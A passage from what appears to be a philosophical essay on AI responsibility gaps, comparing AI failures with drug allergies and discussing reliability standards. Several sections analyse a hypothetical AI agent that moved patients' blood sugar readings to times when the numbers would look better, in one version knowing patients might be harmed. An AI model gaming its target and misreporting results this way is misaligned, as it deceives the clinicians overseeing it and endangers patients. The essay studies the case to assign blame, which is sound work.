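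If a system is so complex that the only workable explanation of what it did refers to what it wanted and believed, List takes this as evidence that it really is an agent. A thermostat fails this test because we can explain it well enough as a switch, and a simple chess computer fails it too. It makes no difference that the system runs only on computation, since a person is made only of cells.

List also doesn't think that an agent has to be unpredictable. He dislikes alcohol and always orders something else in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he still chooses his drink. Sparrow made a similar point in 2007 when he said that being hard to predict is not enough to make a weapon autonomous. If they are right, Matthias was wrong to base the responsibility gap on unpredictability.

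*AI Wellbeing* (2025) similarly argues that many philosophical accounts of belief and desire would allow language agents to have them, though some theories that tie the mind closely to human psychology might not. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls a system an agent to the degree that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals.

### The case against

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, disagrees. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent to regard its actions as its own and be able to answer for them, and that this requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's output. The model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is and picks one partly at random, and he argues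 that randomness is not choice. He says models that reason step by step only do more of this sampling.

Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, and List agrees. They disagree about whether describing a system's machinery rules out describing it in terms of goals and beliefs. Keshet allows that meaningful thought might have a physical basis, so he needs another reason to think a neural network could not have it. His main reason is that models learn from text and have too little contact with the world the text is about. He adds that models which also take in images and sound still rely mostly on text. This may be true, but it reflects how people have built them so far, and could change.

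Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) make a more sweeping objection in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They distinguish basic agency, which a bacterium has when it swims towards food, from autonomy, which a person has when she reflects on her own values, and from moral agency. They argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency, because they pursue objectives set in advance by people and cannot adapt as living things do.

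It is odd to count a bacterium as an agent but not a system that can plan and carry out a long project, since the bacterium did not choose its goals either. The claim that language models only react to prompts fits a chatbot better than a system that tries another approach when the first one fails. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot criticise. That description fits many child soldiers too, and Sparrow did not think that it took them out of the zone.

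List has the stronger argument about basic agency. It is hard to describe what the blood sugar agent did without mentioning its goal, and anyone trying to stop it from doing the same thing again would have to think about that goal.

### Which kind of agency a gap needs

Goal-directed behaviour is not moral agency, however. List thinks great apes probably have free will in his sense, but that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which non-human animals largely lack. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear has a goal, but no one thinks it deserves blame.

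The bear doesn't leave a responsibility gap either. If a keeper left its cage open, the keeper is to blame, and if it wandered out of the forest, the campers were unlucky. The same is true of animals that people train and rely on. Suppose a guide dog with a perfect record suddenly chases a cat and pulls its owner into the road. The dog acted on a goal, but if its trainers did their work properly, few people would feel that someone ought to be blamed but can't be found. So a machine could be an agent in the basic sense without leaving a gap when it fails.

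The thirteen-year-old girl is a harder case than the dog because she partly understands that what she did was wrong. People begin to blame her and then hesitate. If anything leaves the kind of responsibility gap Sparrow describes, it is probably this partial moral understanding. This fits Sparrow and Hatherley's definition of pseudo-agency, because a machine can plan a long task without being morally responsible for anything.

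The premise can also be read more loosely. In *Killer Robots*, the problem begins once a machine's actions no longer count as those of the people who set it going, and that might be true of a machine with goals but no moral understanding. On this reading, some AI agents may already be pseudo-agents. But then the guide dog should also create a responsibility gap, and it doesn't seem to. The stricter reading is more plausible, and it makes the claim that no system is a pseudo-agent easier to defend.

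Even so, the claim is less secure than it was in 2019. In April 2025 Formosa and colleagues described a hypothetical machine, without consciousness, that could analyse complex situations, pick out the moral considerations and weigh them against each other in a wide range of new cases. They thought it might count as a limited moral agent. The best language models can now do all of this in writing. Keshet and List's other opponents would dispute whether the models understand what they write or are only very good at producing it, and nobody has a test that would settle the question. Sparrow, who emphasises suffering, would presumably say that such a model is not responsible for anything. But he would say the same of the child soldiers, whose case is the reason he thinks there is a gap.

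Some writers would rather not make responsibility depend on what kind of thing an AI system is. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap is always either a problem of many hands or a question about group responsibility. If so, Sparrow and Hatherley were wrong to make a gap depend on the machine's agency, though they could still be right that medical AI doesn't create one. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) worries that treating AI agents as persons, even in a limited way, would encourage "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the system for what they did themselves.

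Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign when it is useful, so they need not first discover whether machines are really persons. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused if the owner is far away or hard to find, even though no one believes the ship is conscious. They suggest that courts might do something similar with an AI agent that earned its own running costs and outlived its owner. This could be a sensible way to compensate victims, but selling a ship does not show that the ship was to blame, so the comparison does not settle whether an AI can be morally responsible.

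Much therefore depends on why the agent moved the blood sugar readings. If it had only found a way to keep the numbers down, it was more like the guide dog than the girl, and Sparrow and Hatherley's conclusion still holds, even though a drug could not have done the same thing. If it had noted in its plan that patients might be harmed, and had gone ahead anyway because the numbers would look better, it was much closer to the aircraft that bombed the prisoners.

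## What can and cannot be foreseen about an allergic reaction and about an AI failure

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* describes an allergic reaction that no one could reasonably have anticipated. But doctors anticipate a good deal about allergic reactions. Those who prescribe penicillin know that in rare cases it can cause anaphylaxis, a sudden and sometimes fatal reaction, but they don't know which patients will have it.

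A person might fail to foresee at least four things about a harm. The first is the single event, such as this patient reacting to this dose. The second is the rate, or how often the harm happens across many patients. The third is the kind of harm, if no one has ever come across it, and the fourth is who is susceptible to it.

People often know some of these without the others. An actuary can forecast fairly well how many forty-year-olds will die next year, and knows that smokers are more likely to be among them, but cannot say which individuals will die. So if someone claims that no one could have anticipated an allergic reaction or an AI failure, it matters which of the four they mean.

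### How a drug allergy comes about

Pharmacologists divide harmful drug reactions into two types. Type A reactions follow from what the drug does in the body. They usually get worse as the dose goes up, and anyone who takes enough of the drug can have one. For example, antibiotics often give children diarrhoea because they disturb the bacteria in the gut. Type B reactions, which include drug allergies, are unrelated to the drug's intended effect and happen only in predisposed people. Han, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Hypersensitivity reactions to small molecule drugs*, estimate that type B reactions make up 10–15% of harmful drug reactions, while *De-Labelling Penicillin Allergies in the Paediatric Emergency Department* gives a figure of 20%.

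Doctors often call type A reactions "predictable" and type B reactions "unpredictable". Here "unpredictable" means that nobody could work out the reaction from the way the drug treats disease. The term is a little misleading, because doctors may still know how common the reaction is.

An immediate allergy to a drug like penicillin normally takes at least two exposures. Penicillin molecules are too small to provoke the immune system by themselves, but they bind to the body's own proteins, and the immune system may treat the combination as foreign. If it does, it produces IgE antibodies, which attach to mast cells, immune cells that contain histamine. The patient is now sensitised but feels well. When she takes the drug again, it links these antibodies together, and within minutes the cells release histamine and other substances that cause hives, wheezing or anaphylaxis.

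A first allergic reaction is especially hard to foresee. A patient who took penicillin last year without trouble may have been sensitised by that course, even though she and her doctor have some reason to think the drug is safe for her. A different drug with a similar structure can also sensitise her.

According to *The Modified THP-1 Activation Assay*, hypersensitivity reactions usually become apparent only once a drug is on the market, because researchers lack good experimental models for predicting them. The makers of a new drug may therefore not know how often it causes allergic reactions or what form they will take, whereas doctors have had decades to learn this about penicillin.

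### Penicillin

The risk of anaphylaxis from penicillin depends on who takes it and how. *Penicillin Allergy Testing and Delabeling for Patients Who Are Prescribed Penicillin* (Providencia, Aali and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence for the World Health Organization. In the records of Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider, anaphylaxis followed about one in 255,000 oral courses of penicillin and one in 124,000 injected courses. The risk is higher for people with rheumatic heart disease who have repeated injections of a long-acting penicillin, of whom between one and three in every thousand have anaphylaxis.

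Most people who have anaphylaxis recover. *Global Burden of Drug‐Induced Anaphylaxis Associated With 33 Classes of Antibiotics (1968–2024)* uses a worldwide database and finds that 1.23% of reported cases with a known outcome were fatal. Because the database includes only reported cases, it cannot show how often anaphylaxis happens, and the fatality rate may be too high.

A doctor can therefore foresee the kind of harm and roughly how common it is. She can ask about earlier reactions to find out who is susceptible, but the answers are often wrong. Just under 10% of Americans who use health care have a penicillin allergy on their records, but proper testing confirms the allergy in fewer than 5% of people with such a record.

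She could also give everyone a skin test first, as regulations in mainland China require, but the World Health Organization advises against this. Skin tests correctly clear about 97% of people who are not allergic, but detect only about 31% of those who are. These figures come from people who thought they were allergic, so the tests may perform differently in everyone else. If they performed equally well, testing 255,000 people before a course of tablets would wrongly keep about 8,000 of them off penicillin, and would probably still miss the one person who was going to have anaphylaxis.

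A doctor who asks about past reactions, hears of none and prescribes penicillin has taken reasonable care, even though she knows the drug occasionally causes allergic reactions. The managers of a company that sells a hundred million courses of the tablets can expect about 400 cases of anaphylaxis. Whether this makes them responsible is a further question, but they can't say the reactions surprised them.

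### Abacavir

Abacavir is a drug for HIV. Early estimates were that 5 to 8% of patients had a hypersensitivity reaction to it in the first six weeks, with symptoms such as fever, rash, vomiting and trouble breathing. The symptoms go away when the patient stops taking the drug, but restarting it can cause a life-threatening reaction. Doctors could warn patients about all this, but they could not tell who would react.

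In 2002 two research groups independently reported that patients who reacted to abacavir tended to carry a gene variant called HLA-B*57:01. Genes of this family produce the molecules that cells use to display fragments of protein to the immune system. The drug seems to bind to the molecule this variant produces and change which fragments it displays, so that the immune system attacks the body's own cells.

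Mallal, Phillips and colleagues (2008), in *HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir*, tested whether a gene test could prevent these reactions. Their trial, PREDICT-1, recruited 1,956 patients in 19 countries who had never taken abacavir. GlaxoSmithKline, which made the drug, paid for the trial. The researchers took blood from all the patients and randomly divided them into two groups. They tested one group's blood immediately and gave abacavir only to people without the variant. Everyone in the other group was eligible for abacavir, as was normal at the time, and the researchers tested their blood at the end of the trial. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which group each patient was in.

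An infection or a reaction to another drug is easy to mistake for a reaction to abacavir. The researchers therefore checked every suspected case six to ten weeks later by putting abacavir on the patient's skin under a patch and looking for a raised reaction. The patch test could not have replaced the gene test, because it works only on people who have already taken the drug.

The patch test confirmed reactions in 23 of 842 patients in the unscreened group (2.7%) and in none of the 802 in the screened group. Doctors had diagnosed more reactions, in 7.8% of the unscreened patients and 3.4% of the screened ones. Most or all of the diagnoses in the screened group were probably mistaken. In earlier blinded trials, doctors had diagnosed the same reaction in 2 to 7% of patients who were not taking abacavir.

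In the unscreened group, none of the 794 people without the variant had a confirmed reaction, while 23 of the 48 carriers did. A negative test therefore almost rules out a reaction, but someone who tests positive has roughly even odds of having one. Doctors can identify who is susceptible, but still can't predict which of those people will react, so they avoid giving the drug to any of them, including those who would have been fine.

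Mounzer, Hsu and colleagues (2019) note in *HLA-B\*57:01 screening and hypersensitivity reaction to abacavir between 1999 and 2016* that the test entered treatment guidelines in 2008. According to *The Importance of Patient-Specific Factors for Hepatic Drug Response and Toxicity*, American and European regulators now require it.

If a carrier had a severe reaction to abacavir in 2000, that was bad luck. By 2012 people knew that a test could identify carriers, so a doctor was negligent if a patient had the same reaction because the doctor had not bothered with the test.

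The years in between are harder to judge. After 2002, a well-read specialist would have known about the gene, and clinics in Western Australia, Brighton and France reported fewer suspected reactions once they stopped giving abacavir to carriers. But Mallal and colleagues thought earlier studies were too small and too poorly controlled to justify screening everyone. A doctor who didn't order the test in 2005 was probably not negligent, but she could hardly have said that nobody had any idea who was at risk.

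### Cetuximab

Doctors who began using the cancer drug cetuximab had a reaction rate that was wrong for many of their patients. The drug, an antibody that is part mouse and part human, went on sale in the United States in 2004. According to *B Cell Responses in the Development of Mammalian Meat Allergy*, allergic reactions in the clinical trials had been rare and mild. The prescribing information of October 2007, *Erbitux PI*, reported serious reactions in about 3% of patients.

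In North Carolina and Tennessee, however, about 22% of patients had severe reactions, according to *A Review of Alpha-Gal Syndrome for the Infectious Diseases Practitioner*. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Vanderbilt-Ingram researchers find clue to cancer drug allergies* (2008) gives a rate of less than 1% for the Northeast. The 3% may have been a fair national average, but it was a poor guide to the risk in either place. Doctors learned from talking to one another that colleagues in the Southeast were seeing more reactions.

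*Cetuximab-induced anaphylaxis and IgE specific for galactose-alpha-1,3-galactose* (2008) reports that 25 of 76 patients treated with cetuximab had a hypersensitivity reaction. Before treatment, 17 of these 25 had IgE antibodies against the drug in their blood, compared with one of the 51 who did not react. The researchers also found the antibodies in 20.8% of control subjects from Tennessee, 6.1% of those from northern California and 0.6% of those from Boston.

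This was odd, because a first dose should at most sensitise a patient. Something other than cetuximab must have sensitised these people already.

The drug's manufacturers helped the researchers work out what the antibodies recognised. *Isotype diversity of antibodies specific for component allergens* explains that the standard drug came from a line of mouse cells, and that the company ImClone supplied a version from hamster cells. The patients' antibodies stuck only to the version from mouse cells, which suggested that they recognised something the mouse cells had added to the protein after making it. That addition was a sugar called galactose-alpha-1,3-galactose, or alpha-gal, which is found in mammals other than primates.

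In 2009 researchers reported the same antibodies, which target the sugar alpha-gal, in 24 people who had become allergic to red meat. Reactions to the cancer drug cetuximab were also concentrated in the areas where people catch Rocky Mountain spotted fever, which ticks carry. *From vector to allergen* describes how this led researchers to tick bites, which can make people produce antibodies against alpha-gal. People with these antibodies may next be exposed to the sugar through red meat or cetuximab.

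In 2005 oncologists had no reason to ask patients about ticks, but today it would be careless not to. Eli Lilly, which sells cetuximab, lists tick bites and red meat allergy as possible risk factors and tells doctors to consider a blood test for alpha-gal antibodies before treatment. It warns that a negative result does not rule out a severe reaction, and eight of the 25 patients who reacted in the 2008 study had no antibodies beforehand. But the test can identify people who don't know they are at risk. *Cetuximab Hypersensitivity in the Setting of Asymptomatic Alpha-Gal Sensitization* (Emerson, Mundy and colleagues, 2025) describes a 66-year-old man with throat cancer whose blood test showed that he was sensitised, although meat had never made him ill.

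### When a harm becomes foreseeable

Someone who calls a reaction unforeseeable therefore needs to say when it was unforeseeable. Doctors could not have foreseen who would react to abacavir in 2000 or to cetuximab in 2005, but they often can now. It would be unfair to blame them for what they did before anyone knew about the gene or the ticks.

Where a person was can also affect what they could foresee. Two oncologists in 2006, one in Nashville and one in Boston, might have read the same prescribing information. Suppose that three of the first ten patients in Nashville had severe reactions. If the true rate were 3%, this would happen only about once in 360 times. The Nashville oncologist, unlike the one in Boston, would have had good reason to suspect that something was wrong before anyone had published anything about it.

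The date also depends on how hard people look, since a harm can remain unforeseen because nobody has tried to foresee it, and not only because it is hard to foresee. If the doctors in the Southeast had not compared notes, people might have blamed the reactions on bad luck for several more years.

### Why a single AI output is hard to predict

Matthias attributed unpredictability mainly to machines that keep learning in use. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) point out that "frozen" systems, which stop learning before release, can be unpredictable too. They think frozen systems are the more realistic worry, because regulators are unlikely to let a machine that could injure people change its behaviour after it has passed its safety tests.

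To build a system like the program that reads chest scans, developers adjust a complicated mathematical function until it gives the right answers for a large set of examples. They cannot be sure what it will do with a scan unlike any of those examples. Fernández Llorca and colleagues give two main reasons. The examples may not cover some kinds of case well enough, or the function may overfit, matching the examples too closely, including their accidental features, and so doing badly on new cases. In both situations, a difference in the scan that a person would barely notice can completely change the answer.

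The developers therefore can't say in advance which scans the program will get wrong. If they could, they would try to correct the mistakes. But they can estimate how often it will be wrong by running it on thousands of new scans for which they already know the answers and counting its errors. If it misses 4% of the tumours in a large sample, it will probably miss about 4% in similar patients. They can do this without understanding how the function works, just as doctors knew how often abacavir caused reactions before they knew about the gene.

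Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, classifies harms by whether the people involved foresaw what the machine would do and whether they foresaw the harm that followed. Errors within a known error rate count as foreseen, even though nobody wanted them. This makes sense for the rate and kind of harm, but not for the single event.

Porter is right to separate what the machine does from the harm it causes, because people may foresee the behaviour but not the harm. She imagines a study robot that helps a gifted seventeen-year-old with an essay on the Holocaust. It gives more and more detailed answers, ending with graphic accounts of medical experiments on children, and the pupil has flashbacks for weeks. The makers might have foreseen how detailed the answers would become, but not that they would distress the pupil. In another of her examples,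 nobody foresaw either the robot's movement or the injury. A care-home robot that helps residents to stand up wrenches an old man's shoulders because he gives it an unusual instruction while a lawnmower is running outside.

Her scheme is less helpful about negligence. If a car's developers are in a hurry and overlook the effect of dappled sunlight on its sensors, she counts the resulting accident as a foreseen harm, even though they did not foresee it. They are to blame because they should have foreseen it, and a scheme that classifies harms by what people actually foresaw has no obvious place for such cases.

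### When nobody knows the error rate

An error rate from a trial applies only to patients and conditions like those in the trial. As Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain, data-driven systems often perform badly when the cases in use differ even slightly from those in training. Image-recognition programs can fail to recognise familiar objects in new lighting, from a new angle or against a new background. This is partly because they learn which things go together rather than what causes what. A program trained only on pictures of cows in fields may not recognise a cow on a beach.

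Suppose that 95% of the scans in a trial came from one make of scanner and 5% from another. If the program missed 3% of tumours on the first make and 23% on the second, it would miss 4% overall. The developers could honestly publish that figure, but at a hospital that had only the second make, the program would miss almost one tumour in four. The doctors in Tennessee who relied on the 3% figure for cetuximab were in the same situation.

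Untested groups of patients raise the same problem, with drugs as well as with AI. About 85% of the patients in PREDICT-1 were white, and too few came from any other group to analyse separately. *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies* describes another study in which the gene test identified only 8 to 16% of the Black patients who reacted to abacavir. But that study had only 78 Black participants, and the variant is much rarer among Black people. Mallal and colleagues think such results come from doctors wrongly diagnosing the reaction. They cite an American study in which every patient with a confirmed reaction, Black or white, carried the variant. They may well be right, but doctors would have had less reason to disagree if the early studies had included more Black patients.

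In 2004, when cetuximab was new, nobody had any reason to think that patients in Tennessee would react to it differently from patients in Boston. AI developers, however, have known for years that their systems may do worse on unfamiliar equipment and people. If they have tested a program only on adults, they don't know how many tumours it will miss in children, but they know it may miss a larger share than in adults.

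### Fabricated legal citations

Sometimes an AI system fails in a way that is new to the people using it. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the best-known example, the American case *Mata v. Avianca*. Lawyers for a man injured on a flight filed a brief that cited and quoted six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge imposed sanctions on the lawyers in 2023. In several early cases like this, lawyers said they had not known that an AI could make things up, or had thought it was like an ordinary legal database.

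This excuse did not last long. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued an opinion that lawyers must understand what generative AI can and cannot do before they use it for clients, and several state bars gave similar advice. Fabricated citations went from a surprise to a standard warning in about a year, whereas the gene test for abacavir took six years. Lawyers have kept filing fabricated citations, and in 2025 a judge in Colorado found nearly thirty defective citations in a single brief.

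Even in 2023 the excuse was fairly weak. The lawyers may not have known that ChatGPT could invent a case, but lawyers are supposed to read the cases they cite, and if they had tried, they would have found that these did not exist. So ordinary care can catch even a new kind of failure. By contrast, nothing that doctors routinely did in 2000 would have revealed who was going to react to abacavir. According to Restrepo and colleagues, the judge punished the lawyers mainly for vouching for the cases after the court had questioned whether they existed.

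Restrepo and colleagues also argue that fabrication is a "foreseeable engineering risk" because of the way language models work. They use a very simple model of one attention head, the component that determines how much weight each earlier piece of text gets when the system produces the next one. Their model has only four kinds of text, each represented by a vector (a short list of numbers):

- neutral facts, A = (0.4, −0.3, 0)
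- correct law, B = (0.8, 0, 0)
- an unsettled legal question, C = (−0.2, −0.2, 0)
- falsehood, D = (0.9, 0.5, 0)

At each step, the model takes a weighted average of the vectors for all the text so far, giving more weight to those that align with the latest piece. It then scores each of the four kinds of text by taking the dot product of this average with that kind's vector, and produces the kind with the highest score. If the prompt is ACCA, it produces two more As, then six Bs and then a D, when falsehood scores 0.477 and correct law 0.472. Restrepo and colleagues conclude that a system can switch from sound analysis to invention at a step that can be calculated, just when a run of good work has led the lawyer to trust it.

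The arithmetic is right, but the switch from correct law to falsehood comes from the numbers chosen for the model. The dot product of correct law with falsehood is 0.72, but with itself it is 0.64, so in this model a long enough run of correct law will always end in falsehood.

Contrary to their own numbers, they also say that the unsettled question is the main cause of the instability, so that the system is most likely to fail when a lawyer most needs help. The unsettled question has a dot product of −0.28 with falsehood and −0.16 with correct law, so it counts more heavily against falsehood and delays the switch. Without the two Cs, the same four As would lead to a falsehood after four Bs instead of six.

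Restrepo and colleagues admit that the model is a deliberate simplification and that courts can punish lawyers without it. They are right that fabrication is foreseeable, but the many public cases since 2023 are better evidence of this than the model. No one can work out the switching point for a real system with billions of parameters. Like a doctor who prescribes penicillin, a lawyer who uses such a system today knows what may go wrong but not when. The difference is that the lawyer can check every citation before filing the brief.

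### Which AI failures are like the allergy

Some AI failures are like anaphylaxis after penicillin in a patient with no history of allergy. These errors are within the measured rate, they occur on the kind of patients and equipment that the developers tested, and no one had a practical way to identify them beforehand. One example is the tumour that the physician missed because the program was wrong 4% of the time. But if the program gave each result a confidence score, and most of its mistakes had low scores, a hospital that ignored the scores would be more like a clinic that prescribed abacavir without the gene test.

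The program's failure to detect the tumour because of a rare surgical clip is more like the first reactions to cetuximab in Tennessee. But only the first few failures of this kind can be unforeseeable. Once doctors have reported the problem, a hospital that keeps using the program for patients with the same clip can't claim that another missed tumour was unforeseeable.

Many other failures are unanticipated only in the sense that the people involved did not think about them. This is true of a program that does badly on children after its developers tested it only on adults, and of an invented citation in a brief filed in 2026. It is probably also true of the AI agent that moved patients' blood sugar readings to times when the results would look better. The hospital may not have foreseen that particular behavior, but people already knew that a system with a target may meet it in ways nobody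 wanted.

Everyone knows that AI systems sometimes fail on unusual inputs, and a scan with a rare surgical clip in it is an unusual input. But if this general knowledge made the failure foreseeable, every drug allergy would be foreseeable too, because every doctor knows that some patient will react badly to something.

A better test is whether what people knew, or should have known, would have led a careful person to do something that prevented the harm. Programs often do badly on unfamiliar scanners, so a careful hospital would first try a new program on a few hundred of its own scans. If the hospital had the second make of scanner, this trial would probably show that the program was missing far too many tumours. It would not reveal the problem with the clip unless one of those patients had both a clip and a tumour.

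## What "sufficiently reliable" means and how it can be shown

A hospital that tests a new program on its own scans learns roughly how many tumours the program misses. It then has to decide whether that is good enough. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley write that there may be no wrongdoing if the machine was "sufficiently reliable at the task it was expected to perform", but they don't define "sufficiently reliable".

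The word "expected" is somewhat ambiguous. If it referred to whatever buyers expected, a company could make a bad program count as sufficiently reliable by promising very little. A company that sells a program that misses half of all tumours, and says so, is honest, but no hospital should rely on the program. The phrase must mean something like "as reliable as it ought to be", and Simpson and Müller call this standard the tolerance level.

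### The bridge and the flood

The tolerance level is the degree of reliability that morality or the law requires of a system. To set it, people have to weigh the cost of making the system more reliable against how useful it is and how much harm its failures will do. They must also consider who will be harmed, because the people at risk are not always those who benefit.

Simpson and Müller's main example is a bridge. Its tolerance level might require it to last 100 years, cope with temperatures from −20 to 50°C, survive an earthquake of magnitude 5 and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If the bridge collapses, these requirements help investigators decide who is responsible. A driver who took a 7-ton truck across it would be responsible. So would an engineer who put too much sand in the concrete and, probably, the inspector who approved it. If the engineer followed a legal standard that was too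 lax, and had no reason to know this, the responsibility is public.

Now suppose that the river knocks the bridge down after rain so heavy that it would be expected at most once in 300 years. Simpson and Müller think there may be no one to blame, because building a bridge that could withstand so much water would have used money that was better spent elsewhere.

This is right about the engineer, but it may not be right about everyone else. A bridge that stands for 100 years has about a 28% chance of being hit by at least one such flood. Building it to withstand one might still be a waste of money, but someone should be ready to close the road when the river gets that high. If the road stayed open, some of the deaths may be the fault of whoever should have closed it.

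The phrase "sufficiently reliable" combines how reliable a program is, which engineers can measure, with how reliable it ought to be, which is a moral judgement. The term "tolerance level" separates the two, but it does not tell anyone how reliable a bridge or a program should be. If the tolerance level is simply the reliability that morality requires, then obviously no one does wrong by failing to provide more, and the only difficulty is deciding where to set it.

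### Mefloquine

Mefloquine is a drug that prevents malaria but gives some people hallucinations. Simpson and Müller suppose that no more than one patient in 1,000 ought to have them. A man called Andy takes the drug and hallucinates. His case doesn't show whether mefloquine is reliable enough, because an acceptable drug would also do this to a few people. Judging the drug requires knowing how many people took it, how well it protected them from malaria and how many of them hallucinated.

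A few cases are not much better evidence than one. If two of the first 1,000 patients hallucinate, that is twice the permitted rate, but a drug that meets the permitted rate would still produce two or more cases about a quarter of the time. If 30 of the first 10,000 hallucinate, bad luck is no longer a believable explanation, because such a drug would produce 30 or more cases only about once in four million tries.

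Mefloquine also shows how Simpson and Müller's wording can mislead. They say that no one is to blame for the harm when a system performs "outside its tolerance level". This makes sense for the bridge, because its tolerance level is mostly a list of conditions and the flood was outside them. But the tolerance level for mefloquine is a rate. If the drug made one patient in 200 hallucinate, most people would say that it was outside its tolerance level, and the company might well be to blame. No one is to blame for the hallucinations that happen while the drug stays within its permitted rate.

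Simpson and Müller seem to mean that nobody is to blame for a failure that nobody was required to prevent. They call the result a "blameworthiness gap" and add that the company may still owe Andy compensation. Such a failure either happens in conditions that the system did not have to withstand or falls within the permitted failure rate.

The program that reads chest scans can fail in both ways. If a 4% miss rate is acceptable, an ordinary missed tumour is like Andy's hallucinations. A tumour it misses because of a rare surgical clip is more like the bridge collapsing in the flood. If a hospital uses the program on children although the designer tested it only on adults, the failure also happens outside the intended conditions, but the hospital is responsible for going outside them. The hospital is like the driver of the 7-ton truck, and Simpson and Müller explicitly exclude such people from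 their rule.

A permitted rate also makes it hard to connect a particular injury with a particular fault. Suppose a careless factory produces a batch of mefloquine that causes three times as many hallucinations as it should. About two thirds of the patients who hallucinated would not have done so if the batch had been good, but no one can tell which patients these are. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) mentions that one test courts have used is whether a product more than doubled the risk. If it did, any given patient's injury more likely than not came from the product. By that standard Andy could blame the factory if his tablets came from the bad batch, with a one in three chance of being wrong.

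### Why fewer deaths is not enough

The obvious way to set a tolerance level for a medical program is to ask whether patients do better with it than without it. Simpson and Müller start from a similar thought, but they are writing about autonomous weapons, which endanger civilians who never agreed to the risk. They give two conditions:

1. The weapons must put civilians at less risk than an army made up only of humans would. If the risk from the human army is r₁ and the risk once robots join it is r₂, then r₂ must be smaller than r₁.
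2. The risk r₂ must be as low as is technologically feasible.

Whichever condition is harder to meet sets the tolerance level.

They explain the first condition with a story about a valley that sometimes floods. The council builds a dam upstream, and the villagers now face a new danger, because the dam might burst. But if the villagers are less likely to drown than before, they have no good reason to object to the dam.

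It matters that each villager is safer, not only that fewer drown. To show why, Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some danger, so about 40 will die if no one acts. Policies E and F are Lenman's, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
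| No action | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F saves nine more people than policy E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before in order to make everyone else safer. Lenman thinks that people who impose a risk must take precautions for the sake of each person they put at risk, and must be able to justify the risk to each of them. It is hard to see how anyone could justify policy F to those million people.

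Policy G is unequal too, but it makes everyone safer than they were. Policy H leads to the same number of deaths and is fairer because it shares the risk equally. Simpson and Müller would choose H if it were available, but they think G is acceptable if it isn't. Rejecting G would mean accepting that we should not protect some people unless we can protect everybody equally, which would rule out many rescues.

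A medical program could easily resemble policy F. Suppose a hospital scans 500 people with lung tumours each year, and 50 of them have badly scarred lungs. Radiologists miss 7% of the tumours in both groups, or 35 in total. The program misses 2% of the tumours in clear lungs, which is nine, and 22% of those in scarred lungs, which is 11. It misses 20 tumours overall, far fewer than the radiologists, but it is about three times as likely as they are to miss a tumour in a patient with scarred lungs. The hospital could avoid this by using the program only on clear lungs and leaving the rest to radiologists. It would then miss about 12 or 13 tumours, and no one would be worse off than with radiologists alone.

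Sparrow and Hatherley remark that doctors must defer to a machine whenever it brings about better outcomes for patients. That remark does not distinguish between these two arrangements. If "better outcomes" means a better total across all patients, doctors would have to defer to the program even for patients with scarred lungs.

Drugs that cause rare allergic reactions resemble policy F in being good for most people and very bad for a few, but they differ from it because nobody knows beforehand who will react. A patient with a serious infection and no history of allergy can reasonably accept penicillin, because as far as anyone can tell she is much safer with it. This changes when a test can identify the people at risk, as happened with abacavir. The same drug can therefore meet the tolerance level before such a test exists and fall short of it afterwards.

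Simpson and Müller's second condition, taken literally, is too demanding for medicine. Having five radiologists check every scan would be technologically feasible, but their other patients would suffer. The condition also fits badly with the bridge example, where they allow the engineer to stop strengthening the bridge because a stronger one would cost too much. They say elsewhere that the point is to take reasonable precautions, which is a better way to put it.

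Simpson and Müller also discuss strict tolerance levels, which permit no failures. If morality sets a strict level, someone is to blame for every failure unless they have an excuse. Their example is a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars. The Rats and Moles get nothing from the cars except the danger of being run over, so someone is to blame each time one of them is run over. Patients are not usually in this position, because the program that might miss their tumour is also their best chance of finding it. A strict level for such programs would also stop hospitals from using them, and would probably stop radiologists from reading scans too.

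### What a trial can rule out

Once people have chosen a tolerance level, they need evidence that the system meets it. For rare harms, this takes far more evidence than most people would guess.

Suppose that 3,000 people take a new drug and none of them has a severe reaction. If the true risk is p, the chance that all 3,000 escape is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the largest risk that fits reasonably well with this result, statisticians usually look for the value of p that would make the chance 5%:

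(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

If nothing goes wrong in a trial of 3,000 patients, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 1 in 1,000. If the risk were any higher, a trial with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the upper bound is about 3/n when nothing goes wrong in n cases. A perfect record in 3,000 patients is therefore only just enough to show that mefloquine meets Simpson and Müller's hypothetical standard.

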